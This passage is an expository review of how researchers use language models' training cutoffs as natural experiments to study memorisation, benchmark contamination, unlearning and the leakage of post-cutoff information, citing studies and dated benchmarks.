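# Using a language model's training cutoff to study what it never saw

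## The training cutoff and the comparison it makes possible

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and it acquires nearly all of its abilities from a fixed collection of documents. The collection ends at a date called the model's training cutoff. According to the developer, it contains nothing, or almost nothing, from after that date. An election held, a drug first named or a puzzle first published after the cutoff is a post-cutoff concept for that model ("concept" here covers events, entities, terms, documents and techniques). The model should have had no chance to learn such concepts in training, so researchers compare them with concepts it could have learned to work out what training did. They use this comparison to study whether a high test score comes from having read the answers, how a model learns a new fact, and whether a method for deleting knowledge has deleted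 it or only hidden it.

### How developers train a model, and why its data stops

Most of the training happens in pretraining. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model starts with random parameters, the numbers that fix how it turns an input into a prediction, and works through the text in batches, assigning a probability to each possible next token. After every batch an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the actual text more probable. In the notation of Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, the step is

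θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

where θ stands for the parameters, Bₜ for the batch at step t, L for the prediction error and η for the size of the step. Recent models usually go through the corpus once. A document leaves its trace only by nudging parameters that also serve every other document, which is why nobody can simply take one document back out of a finished model.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it on examples of good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that pass some check.

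Pretraining used far more data than the later stages in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released all of its data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at about 45 billion tokens, which is less than one percent of the pretraining figure. Most of what such a model can report about the world therefore comes from pretraining.

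The training data has to end at some date because a developer must collect, deduplicate and filter it before training, which itself takes weeks or months. The model's parameters normally don't change after release. The US company Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5.1 on a mix of public web text, private datasets and text generated by other models, with data up to June 2026, and released it on 1 September. The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), gives June 2026 as both the training data cutoff and the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a single knowledge cutoff, 30 April 2026. Either model can read newer text through a search tool, but this does not change its parameters.

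### The model that nobody trained

Suppose a model answers a test question correctly, and the question was on the web before its cutoff. To find out how much the training exposure helped, one would need the counterfactual: what the same model would have done had its developer not trained it on that question. Lesci and colleagues define memorisation as the difference between two "potential outcomes",

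Y(x; trained on x) − Y(x; not trained on x)

where Y is the model's performance on an item x at a given point in training. For an item in the training data, only the first term is observable. The second belongs to a model that does not exist.

The obvious remedy is to train that model. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) proposes a way to do this with fairly little training, by reusing the same batch of models for every example. Each model is trained on a random subset of the data. For each example, the average performance of the models trained on it is then compared with the average of those that were not. Lesci and colleagues object that the resulting average describes an architecture and a training procedure, whereas the question is often about one particular model.

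Cost is the larger obstacle. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. Answering the question by retraining would mean paying most of that again for each concept left out. Frontier models cost far more. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put the most expensive training runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. Leaving a concept out is also difficult, because the developer would have to find every paraphrase and partial mention of it in trillions of tokens.

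Researchers who do retrain therefore use small models or repeat only part of the process. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* that one extensive study that put test questions into pretraining data was limited to 124 million parameters by the expense. Fine-tuning a finished model on the test questions is cheaper, but they think it gives less clear evidence about questions scattered through a pretraining corpus. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) starts from the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 as saved at the end of pretraining, and repeats the midtraining stage with substitute text in some positions. This model and a control then go through post-training with the same settings, so the researchers control how the two models' training text differs. The experiment gives strong evidence about exposure late in a small model's training,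 but it can't substitute for testing exposure during the first five trillion tokens of a large model's training.

Using a post-cutoff concept avoids the expense. The model was not trained on text from after its cutoff, so anyone with access to the model can observe how it performs without that training. But this performance is on different text. A researcher has to use how the model does on a 2026 question it never saw to estimate how it would have done on a 2023 question had it not seen that one either. If questions had been assigned to training at random, the estimate would be right on average, and a simple difference between the two groups would measure the effect of training. With a cutoff, the assignment depends on the date instead. Economists call a comparison a natural experiment when circumstances, rather than the researcher, determine which cases get the treatment. *Data Contamination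 Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use the cutoffs of GPT models in this way.

### Three comparisons

A researcher can test one model on items from before its cutoff and items from after it. The model's parameters, training recipe and general ability are the same for both sets, but the items may differ in topic, difficulty, source and how much people have written about them. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), every model with enough items to test was more accurate on forecasting questions that had resolved before its cutoff than on the rest, by between 5 and 26 percentage points. Either memory of the earlier outcomes or greater difficulty in the later questions would produce such a gap.

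A null result is no easier to interpret. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models follow online discussions, found no consistent advantage on older threads, but the older threads came from Stack Exchange between 2008 and 2018 and the newer ones from Hacker News in early 2026. A difference between the two sites could have cancelled out an advantage from memory. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's top-five hit rate was 1.6 points higher for the potentially exposed period, with an interval from −5.3 to +8.5, but describes the exercise as observational and "not a randomized test". It adds that the interval cannot bound the effect of contamination (the presence of test material in the training data), because the two periods also differ in their numbers of papers and perhaps in difficulty.

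Another way to use the cutoff is to give the same items to models with earlier and later cutoffs. Any other difference between the models, such as size, data quality or post-training, can be mistaken for an effect of exposure. The best way to limit this problem is to use a family of models built to the same recipe. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) used two such families. One of them, ChronoGPT, has about 1.55 billion parameters and a checkpoint (a saved copy) with a cutoff at the end of every year from 1999 to 2024. They gave the models a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2 percent. They then compared each checkpoint they had selected with the next one, using the outcomes published between the two cutoffs. Only two of the five comparisons favoured the later checkpoint. Each comparison rested on 16 to 20 quarters,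 and the uncertainty was too large to confirm or rule out memory in these small models.

Their study also shows that random guessing is the wrong baseline for a model that has not seen the answers. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the checkpoint with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024. It could not have known those outcomes, but its general leanings about dates and eras happened to line up with them. A modern model benefits from the same luck, apart from anything it remembers.

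A training cutoff lets researchers compare a concept removed from a model with one the same model never learned. This comparison matters for unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on chosen material. The researcher removes one concept, picks another that appeared only after the cutoff, and puts both through the same tests or the same further training. The model and this later treatment are the same for both concepts, but the concepts still differ in everything else, including how much the model has already learned about related subjects.

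The closest thing to a controlled version of this comparison uses invented facts. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a small Qwen model made-up facts in paired runs. One run stated each fact and the other withheld it, but the model saw the same names, answers and sentence patterns equally often in both. Further training on unrelated facts then made the learned ones fade. When Zhou taught the facts again, the model relearned the faded ones faster than it learned the withheld ones. The match was imperfect, because the faded facts still had some advantage at the time of comparison, and Zhou had to adjust for it statistically. Fading under further training is also a different process from deliberate removal. But the pairing controls for differences between concepts, which picking a post-cutoff concept from the news cannot do.

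### Difference-in-differences

The comparison across items and the comparison across models have different weaknesses, and a standard method from economics, difference-in-differences, combines them. Take model A with an earlier cutoff and model B with a later one. Give both models items that both could have seen, and items that only B could have seen. The estimated effect of exposure is

(B − A on items only B could have seen) − (B − A on items both could have seen)

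The following scores are invented for illustration.

| | Items both could have seen | Items only B could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (earlier cutoff) | 55% | 30% |
| Model B (later cutoff) | 70% | 60% |

Model B scores 30 points higher than model A on the newer items, which only B could have seen. B also scores 15 points higher on the older items, which both could have seen, so its later cutoff does not explain that part of its lead. The estimated effect of exposure is therefore (60 − 30) − (70 − 55) = 15 points. Comparing each model's scores on the two sets gives the same answer. A drops 25 points from the older items to the newer ones, while B drops 10 points even though both sets predate its cutoff, which suggests that the newer items are harder. Lost exposure may therefore not explain all of A's drop, which is 15 points larger than B's.

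This comparison assumes that B's general advantage over A is the same on both sets. If so, B would have scored 45% on the newer items without exposure to them. No one can check that figure, since no unexposed B exists. If a stronger model's lead grows on harder questions, and B's general lead on the newer items is actually 25 points, exposure contributed only 5 points. The estimate also depends on whether B's advantage is treated as a fixed number of points or as a ratio. If B always scores 70/55 of what A scores, its unexposed score would be about 38%, and the effect of exposure would be 22 points.

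Lesci and colleagues apply the method within a single training run. They compare checkpoints from before and after the model trains on a batch, with text it never trains on as the control. Their main assumption is "parallel trends", meaning that without training on the batch, performance on both groups of text would have changed by the same amount. They also assume "no anticipation", meaning that training on an item has no effect before it happens. In the version with cutoffs, "no anticipation" fails if newer material leaked into A's data or if A had already trained on something closely related.

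Their choice of control text from after both models' cutoffs is worth copying where possible, because neither model could have memorised it. In the invented example, both models could have seen the control items, and B may have memorised them better than A did. Singh and colleagues found that larger models gain more from contamination than smaller ones, at least where there is still room to improve. If B is the larger model, part of its 15-point lead on the older items could come from memory, in which case subtracting the full lead would make the estimate too low.

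### Why a cutoff is not random assignment

Unlike a coin toss, a cutoff date does not make exposure independent of everything else about an item and a model. For items, this is because the subjects people write about change, puzzle setters make their puzzles harder, and older items have had longer to accumulate discussion on the web.

A model's cutoff is even harder to separate from its other characteristics. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from seven developers rate 1,946 company earnings calls from 2024 on qualities such as sentiment and clarity, and asked whether different cutoffs explained why the ratings disagreed. They describe the cutoff as "almost perfectly collinear with the model itself". OpenAI's model had a cutoff of October 2023 and Google's had a cutoff of January 2025, so any difference between their ratings could come from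 fifteen months of extra data or from anything else the two companies do differently. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) notes that newer models are both more capable and more exposed to the test questions, so it compares each question with a paraphrase of it instead of comparing exposed models with unexposed ones.

Comparing models from the same developer doesn't fully separate the effect of the cutoff from other differences between them. The four models in the comparison table on Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.1 have cutoffs from February 2025 to June 2026, and the models with later cutoffs have higher prices. Even in the ChronoGPT family, the checkpoint with the latest cutoff was trained on more text in total than the earlier ones.

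Boustanifar and Mansouri partly got around this problem by using two models whose cutoffs fell within their sample period, Qwen in June 2024 and DeepSeek in July. They measured how far each model's ratings were from the consensus before and after its cutoff, and used the five models whose exposure did not change during 2024 to remove changes over time that were common to all the models. Qwen's distance from the consensus did not change, while DeepSeek's grew by 0.020, against an average distance of 0.46. The researchers doubt that contamination caused even this increase, because the sentiment ratings, which leaked news coverage should have affected most, barely changed. Comparing each model with itself removes fixed differences between developers, but the design works only if cutoffs fall within the sample period, as they did for two of the seven models, and the stated dates are correct.

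## Why a post-cutoff concept may not be wholly new to the model

All of these comparisons assume that the model never saw the post-cutoff concept and so knows nothing about it. That can be wrong in two ways. Information about the concept may have reached the model despite the cutoff, either in training or in text it read while answering. Even if none did, the model could still infer much of the concept from what it already knew. More accurate dates would help with the first problem but not the second.

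### What the stated date covers

Developers publish a cutoff date to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable. They do not guarantee that the model saw nothing later, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Some developers give no date, and some give two. AI21's Jamba Large 1.7, for example, has a cutoff of March or August 2024, depending on the source. When a developer publishes no date, *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well models check citations, uses an upper bound inferred partly from the model's release date.

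The cutoff date may also cover only pretraining. The examples and human preferences that developers collect later for post-training can mention newer events. OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of data from after its cutoff. Roberts and colleagues, who used that cutoff for their natural experiment, noted that the same may be true of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Paleka and colleagues found a possible case of post-cutoff knowledge in GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that it knew of no such meeting. When they added a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) stating its cutoff as November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The meeting was not officially announced until 8 November, but the press had discussed a possible visit in October. The answer may therefore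 have been a guess, and the researchers do not count it as confirmed leakage. Either way, the model's first reply was poor evidence of what it could produce.

### Measuring where knowledge ends

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's knowledge of a source ends at the model's reported cutoff. They collected monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023, of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability, so the model best matches the versions from the month with the lowest average perplexity. They call this month the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

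Several of the models had trained only on the Pile, a public dataset that includes three copies of Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020. Their effective cutoff was March 2020, as expected. RedPajama's effective cutoff was in 2019, even though its training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found two causes. New web crawls contain many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The software meant to remove duplicates also missed many, including a pair in one dataset that differed only in spacing. As a result, over 80 percent of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.

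RedPajama trained on the 2023 articles, but its effective cutoff is 2019 because older versions outnumbered them. The method finds the version a model learned best, whereas a researcher choosing post-cutoff concepts needs to know the latest text that could have been in the model's training data.

The method also works less well on newer models. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) extended it to five more models and found that it missed the end of the training data by an average of 2.71 years across 13 models. Their own probe uses verb tense. They give a model words such as "In 2019 there" and compare the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". They take the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable as the model's current year, and this estimate was off by about ten months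 on average. When they asked two OLMo 2 models for the current year directly, the answers varied until post-training and then settled on 2023, the most common year in the post-training data. A model's own statement of the date is therefore weak evidence about its pretraining.

Another approach is to ask a model about dated events and look for a drop in its scores. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, and used an algorithm to find the dates at which average scores fell. GPT-4o's scores fell in October 2023, consistent with its stated cutoff. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell at its stated cutoff of September 2021 and again in April 2022, which suggests that it had partial knowledge of the seven months in between.

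Many other models showed two drops. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the drops may correspond to different stages of training. However, in their results, models from nine developers show a drop in February 2023. The developers may have shared a source of web data, but the questions may also have become harder at that point, in which case the drop would not be evidence about training.

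Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, used 2,226 multiple-choice questions about US economic figures, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. GPT-5's measured knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, matching its stated cutoff. That of Llama 3.3 70B ended in mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff, although the same model did well on the news questions until 2023. The estimates for two Llama models vary by years:

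| Evidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's stated cutoff | December 2023 | December 2023 |
| Last drop on news questions | March 2023 | September 2023 |
| Verb tense | April 2023 | not tested |
| Economic and financial questions | not tested | mid-2021 |
| Best-matching Wikipedia version | May 2019 | not tested |

A model's knowledge extends further in some subjects than in others, so a researcher has to measure it on the same kind of material as the planned test.

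### Later information that arrives with the question

A model can also read about a post-cutoff event while answering. Paleka and colleagues report that the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration when the model's cutoff was November 2024. Researchers can avoid the app's system prompt and web search by using the developer's API, but they still depend on the developer not to change the model behind a given name. Paleka and colleagues think the vast majority of providers issue a new version name when the parameters change, but Qian and colleagues excluded one model because they couldn't verify which model was answering.

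Forecasting researchers often use a search engine's date filter to limit a model's web search to pages from before a given date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. A model then checked the 38,879 pages they retrieved for later information. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the question opened, and for 41 percent, at least one page gave the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81 and 55 percent.

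In their examples, a missile database first published in 2017 had since added launches up to 2023. The text of a 2016 article had not changed, but a list of related stories on the page included a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal an answer. If a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and includes no war, a reader can conclude that none broke out before 2024. Search rankings can also reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

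To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared error of a model's probabilities, so lower is better. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that contained major leaks. They ran this test only on 93 questions for which the search had returned the answer, so the average gain over all questions would be smaller.

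A second model can read each search result before the forecasting model does and discard the leaks. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), such a filter caught 320 of 341 leaks but also discarded 577 clean results. About 1.5 percent of the results it let through were still leaks, and *OracleProto* (2026) reports a similar rate of 1.37 percent. The share of questions affected is higher because the model reads many results for each question. In *Agentic Forecasting*, the audit flagged at least one result for 14 of the 76 questions that involved a web search.

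### Events that people wrote about in advance

*OracleProto* does not count schedules and predictions as leaks, since a forecaster at the time could have read them. That is reasonable for a forecasting test, but in a study of how models learn new things, a concept that people discussed before the cutoff isn't new. *WorldReasoner* (2026), another forecasting test, is stricter and drops a question for any model whose cutoff falls after the question opened, even if the outcome came later.

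Facts in recent news articles are not always new. Pęzik and colleagues used a model to extract 8,415 candidate questions from recent articles, then checked them by hand and kept about one in five. They rejected questions about the date of Rosh Hashanah in 2022, which can be found in any calendar, and the role Volodymyr Zelensky voiced in the Ukrainian release of *Paddington*, an old fact that appeared in a news story from February 2022.

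Showing that a particular document was missing from the training data also does not prove that its concepts were new to the model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that publishing a text influences what other people write. A model that never trained on the text may therefore have trained on writing influenced by it.

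### What a model can infer without exposure

Even with perfect dates, concepts differ in how much of them is new. At one extreme, only the name is new. In November 2022 the World Health Organization adopted "mpox" as a name for monkeypox. A model with data up to 2021 would not have seen the new name in use, but it could have read about the disease's symptoms, how it spreads and which vaccines protect against it, and the spelling of "mpox" hints at the connection. A model that does well on questions about mpox may therefore have learned nothing after 2021 except, at most, one word. Official records can also make an old concept look new. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) found that `torch.Size`, which has been in the PyTorch programming library since its earliest releases, did not appear in the official documentation until July 2024.

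A new fact about a known entity is harder to infer, but often easy to guess. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of who won the US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula in September 2025. A random guess would be right half the time, and a model that knew Sabalenka had beaten Pegula in the previous year's final could reasonably, and correctly, favour her. Numbers can be just as predictable. In Qian and colleagues' data, the option closest to last month's value was correct for 47 percent of the numerical facts, and "unchanged" was correct for the Federal Reserve's interest rate in 78 percent of months.

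Sometimes the parts of a concept are familiar and only their combination is new. At the Grammy Awards in April 2022, John Legend performed his song "Free" with the Ukrainian singer Mika Newton and the poet Lyuba Yakimchuk. Pęzik and colleagues ask what he performed with them. The question names the ceremony and the performers, so the model only has to produce the title. If its training data included the first weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it could guess that the song was about freedom or peace. It would have much more trouble if asked who appeared with Legend.

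A model has the most to learn when a whole domain is new. For a model trained only on text written before 2019, COVID-19 is a new disease with its own vocabulary and a vast literature. The model could still infer from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2004 that a new coronavirus might cause pneumonia, spread between people and lead governments to impose quarantines. It could not infer the names of the variants, the dates of the lockdowns or which vaccines would work. It would therefore score much higher on general questions about the disease than on questions about these details.

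### How exposure builds up before the cutoff

People keep writing about a subject for years after it first appears. When a developer collects training data, an event from five years earlier has had time to appear in histories, tutorials and discussions, while one from the previous month may have only a few news reports. The amount of training text about an event therefore falls gradually as its date gets closer to the cutoff.

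Cipollone and colleagues studied this with 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They tested whether models could complete real code, identify a function from its description and recall the inputs it accepts. Some functions stayed the same in every version, while others changed, appeared or disappeared. The researchers then grouped the releases into ten-month periods by their distance from each model's stated cutoff.

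For models whose cutoffs fell within the range of releases, scores on the changing functions fell by 4.8 points across periods entirely before the cutoff, and by a further 8.3 points after it. Scores on the unchanged functions stayed flat. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs later than every release in the test, but they also did worse on changing functions than on unchanged ones, and the gap grew towards the newest releases.

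Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code using each version had accumulated by training time, rather than to whether the version was released before or after the cutoff. The flat scores on unchanged functions rule out a general difficulty with newer releases. But the comparison doesn't measure how much code existed for each version, and functions that changed recently may be harder for other reasons. The larger fall beyond the cutoff would also be expected if having no exposure at all lowered scores further.

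Inference clearly helped as well. Averaged over all versions, these models scored between about 67 and 79 percent on changing functions, so they remain well above 50 percent even after a total fall of 13 points. A function in a new release usually resembles its predecessor, so a model that knows the old version will often be right about the new one.

Because of this gradual build-up, the training data may contain little more about concepts from just before the cutoff than about those from just after, so comparing the two will understate the effect of training. Using older concepts gives a larger difference in exposure, but the two groups then also differ more in everything else that changes with time.

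### Checks a researcher can run

Before using a cutoff, a researcher can test the model on dated questions about the same subject to see when its scores drop. The questions should require an answer, because post-training may have taught the model to decline questions about events after its stated cutoff. Asking the model what it knows is no substitute for this test. In the study by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 correctly answered 61 percent of the questions whose answers it had separately claimed not to know. Correct answers about unpredictable events after the cutoff are evidence of leakage. Wrong answers are weaker evidence against it, since a model can train on a fact without being able to recall it reliably. If the training data is public, as it is for Olmo 3, the researcher can search it directly for close variants as well as exact matches.

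The scores also need a baseline for guessing, which can be as simple as repeating last month's value. Qian and colleagues left out the numerical questions that could be answered this way and gave each type of Federal Reserve decision equal weight, which lowered the score for guessing to about 27 percent. GPT-5 still scored 33 percent on questions from after its measured cutoff, and the researchers acknowledge that a model could get some of these right by extending a trend.

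An older model that could not have seen any of the items gives another baseline. If it does nearly as well as the model under study, the answers were probably easy to infer. If it does much worse, the reason may be exposure or the older model's weaker inference. Giving the same questions to models with different cutoffs helps separate these two explanations. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), forecasting errors jumped at each model's own cutoff, which was September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Harder questions would have raised both models' errors at the same time.

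Finally, a researcher can leave a gap between the stated cutoff and the first item. Paleka and colleagues recommend a few months, and note that the release date is a strict upper limit on the cutoff as long as the parameters and the system prompt stay the same. For Claude Fable 5.1, starting from the release date excludes only two months of items. The researcher should measure the gap to the first public mention of a concept, not to the event or the paper that made it famous. The researcher should also record whether the model searched the web, because a model with a search tool may not use it. Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a search tool for 16,444 programming questions, each of which specified the library version, and it never used the tool.

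## Scores on dated test questions before and after the cutoff

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks are released all at once, so all their questions fall on the same side of a model's cutoff. Roberts and colleagues, who introduced the before-and-after design, needed sources that had released similar questions for years before and after the cutoff. They chose Codeforces, a competitive programming site with problems from 2010 onwards, and Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, usually solved with a short program, with problems from 2001 onwards. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both had a stated cutoff of September 2021.

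In March 2023, Horace He posted on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

### Success and popularity on GitHub

A drop like that could also mean that the recent problems were harder. Roberts and colleagues therefore looked at which problems the models solved, as well as how many. A model that has memorised solutions should do best on the problems that people have copied around the web most often. For each problem, they searched public code on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and counted mentions of the problem's name or number. They then estimated this relationship on each side of the cutoff:

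log(odds of passing a test case) = a + b × difficulty + c × log(GitHub mentions)

On Codeforces, the pass rate is the share of the site's test cases that the model's program gets right. The odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. Raising e to the power c gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when the logarithm of a problem's GitHub mentions rises by one. A ratio of 1 means that the number of mentions makes no difference among problems of equal difficulty. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals.

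| | Problems from before the cutoff | Problems from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Codeforces | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | 1.478 (1.206 to 1.749) | no problem solved |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Project Euler | 1.277 (0.986 to 1.567) | no problem solved |

The Codeforces rows cover 6,738 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. For GPT-4, the association between mentions and passing was small among the earlier problems. If the logarithm is natural, a problem with 100 times as many mentions as another had about 22 percent higher odds of a pass, enough to raise a pass rate from 50 percent to 55. The association disappeared after the cutoff, and the interval for the later problems is narrow enough to exclude the earlier value.

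The loss of popular problems' advantage after the cutoff is stronger evidence of memorisation than a fall in scores. If Codeforces problems had simply become harder in late 2021, GPT-4's scores would have dropped, but popular problems should have kept any advantage that came from something unrelated to training, such as clearer wording. An advantage from memorisation should vanish, because copies people posted after September 2021 should not have reached the model. Any other explanation has to account for the change in which problems the model solved, and a general rise in difficulty does not do that by itself.

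One alternative explanation is that GPT-4 solved too few recent problems for any pattern to show, but this is unlikely on Codeforces, because difficulty still strongly predicted success after the cutoff. However, the link with difficulty also weakened, from an odds ratio of 0.084 to 0.204, so popularity was not the only factor whose relation to success changed. The problems themselves also changed, with the median length of the test inputs shown rising from 18 characters to 38. Roberts and colleagues counted GitHub mentions in July 2023, when people had had at most 22 months to copy the later problems, so the counts may be a poorer measure of those problems' popularity. Regressions of this kind also normally treat test cases as independent, although a program that fails one test is likely to fail others. If this regression did the same, the true uncertainty is larger than its intervals indicate.

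The evidence is much weaker for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The interval for later problems covers nearly all of the interval for earlier ones, so there may have been no change. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this model trained on more material from after its cutoff than GPT-4 did. Pęzik and colleagues later found that it had partial knowledge of events up to April 2022, which would fit that explanation.

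Neither model solved any of the 72 later Project Euler problems in the analysis, so the result can't show whether the association vanished. The complete failure does suggest that correct answers to earlier problems came from memory. The researchers asked for the answer alone, without a program, and a model that gives the right number without running any code may well have seen it before. But the newer puzzles may simply be harder.

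In a more direct test of memory, the models had to give a problem's title from its number. GitHub mentions made no difference to their success, either before or after the cutoff.

### Benchmarks that keep adding questions

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) turned the design into an ongoing test by collecting dated programming problems and regularly adding new ones. Anyone can use it to test a model on only the problems published after its cutoff. Some models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, scored lower on later problems. The results also suggested that some models had overfitted to HumanEval, an older benchmark with a fixed set of programming problems.

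To avoid contamination, the later problems only need to be absent from the training data. Measuring contamination also requires the earlier and later problems to be alike in every other way, which is much harder to achieve. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all wrote better proofs for competition problems from before their cutoffs, with a difference of 14.4 percent for Gemini. The difference was consistent for the International Mathematical Olympiad but mixed or reversed for the European Girls' and Asian Pacific olympiads, which suggests that the problems' difficulty also mattered. The paper bases its main results on the 29 problems from 2025 competitions, which should have been new to all three models.

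Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, made the comparison more specific to memory. Their benchmark, Live-kBench, uses crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An automated service called Syzbot finds the crashes and reports them to the kernel's developers, and new cases enter the benchmark every week. The first release has 534 bugs reported between April 2024 and December 2025. For each one, an agent (a language model that can search the code, edit it and test the result) has to write a patch.

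Huang and colleagues score the patches in two ways. A patch resolves the crash if 25 attempts to trigger it again all fail. A patch is equivalent if it also has the same structure and logic as the developer's fix, apart from variable names. A second model judges equivalence by a majority of nine votes, and its results matched human judgments about 90 percent of the time in a check based on 79 older bugs. Many different patches can stop a crash, sometimes just by skipping the faulty code. A model that has memorized the published fix should produce that particular patch, so memorization should raise the equivalence rate more than the resolution rate.

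The researchers divided the bugs by whether the developers fixed them before or after the end of January 2025, the stated cutoff of both models in the table.

| | Fixed before cutoff | Fixed after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, crash resolved, average attempt | 77.8% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, equivalent patch, average attempt | 16.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, crash resolved in at least one of ten attempts | 92.2% | 88.9% |
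| Gemini 3 Pro, equivalent patch in at least one of ten attempts | 33.0% | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, crash resolved, average attempt | 67.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, equivalent patch, average attempt | 13.3% | 11.3% |

Huang and colleagues report that agents did up to 25 percent better in relative terms, or 6.8 percentage points, at producing equivalent patches for the earlier bugs. When agents had ten attempts instead of one, the gap in resolved crashes narrowed from 6.3 points to 3.3, but the gap in equivalent patches widened from 2.6 points to 6.8, which is the pattern memory would produce.

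The sample is too small to be sure of this. The percentages correspond to equivalent patches for 72 of 218 earlier bugs and 83 of 316 later ones, and a simple 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +15 points. The two groups of bugs look similar in the parts of the kernel they affect and in the size of the developers' fixes. But a model may also be better at older bugs because its training data contains more about the surrounding code, even if it doesn't contain the fix.

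### The same papers, two kinds of question

*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) challenges the whole design, arguing that whether scores fall after the cutoff depends on the method used to turn source material into questions. It started from a puzzling result in RealMath, a 2025 benchmark by Jie Zhang and others in which a model writes questions from the theorems in dated mathematics papers. Models did no worse on papers from after their cutoffs, even though developers commonly train on mathematics papers.

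Zhang and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini write questions from their theorems. Each question had to have a single definite answer and require at least five steps of reasoning. One example is to give an explicit bound on how far along a monotone sequence one must go to find a stretch where its terms stay close together. After filtering and manual checks, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained. The researchers gave them to eight models from four developers, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

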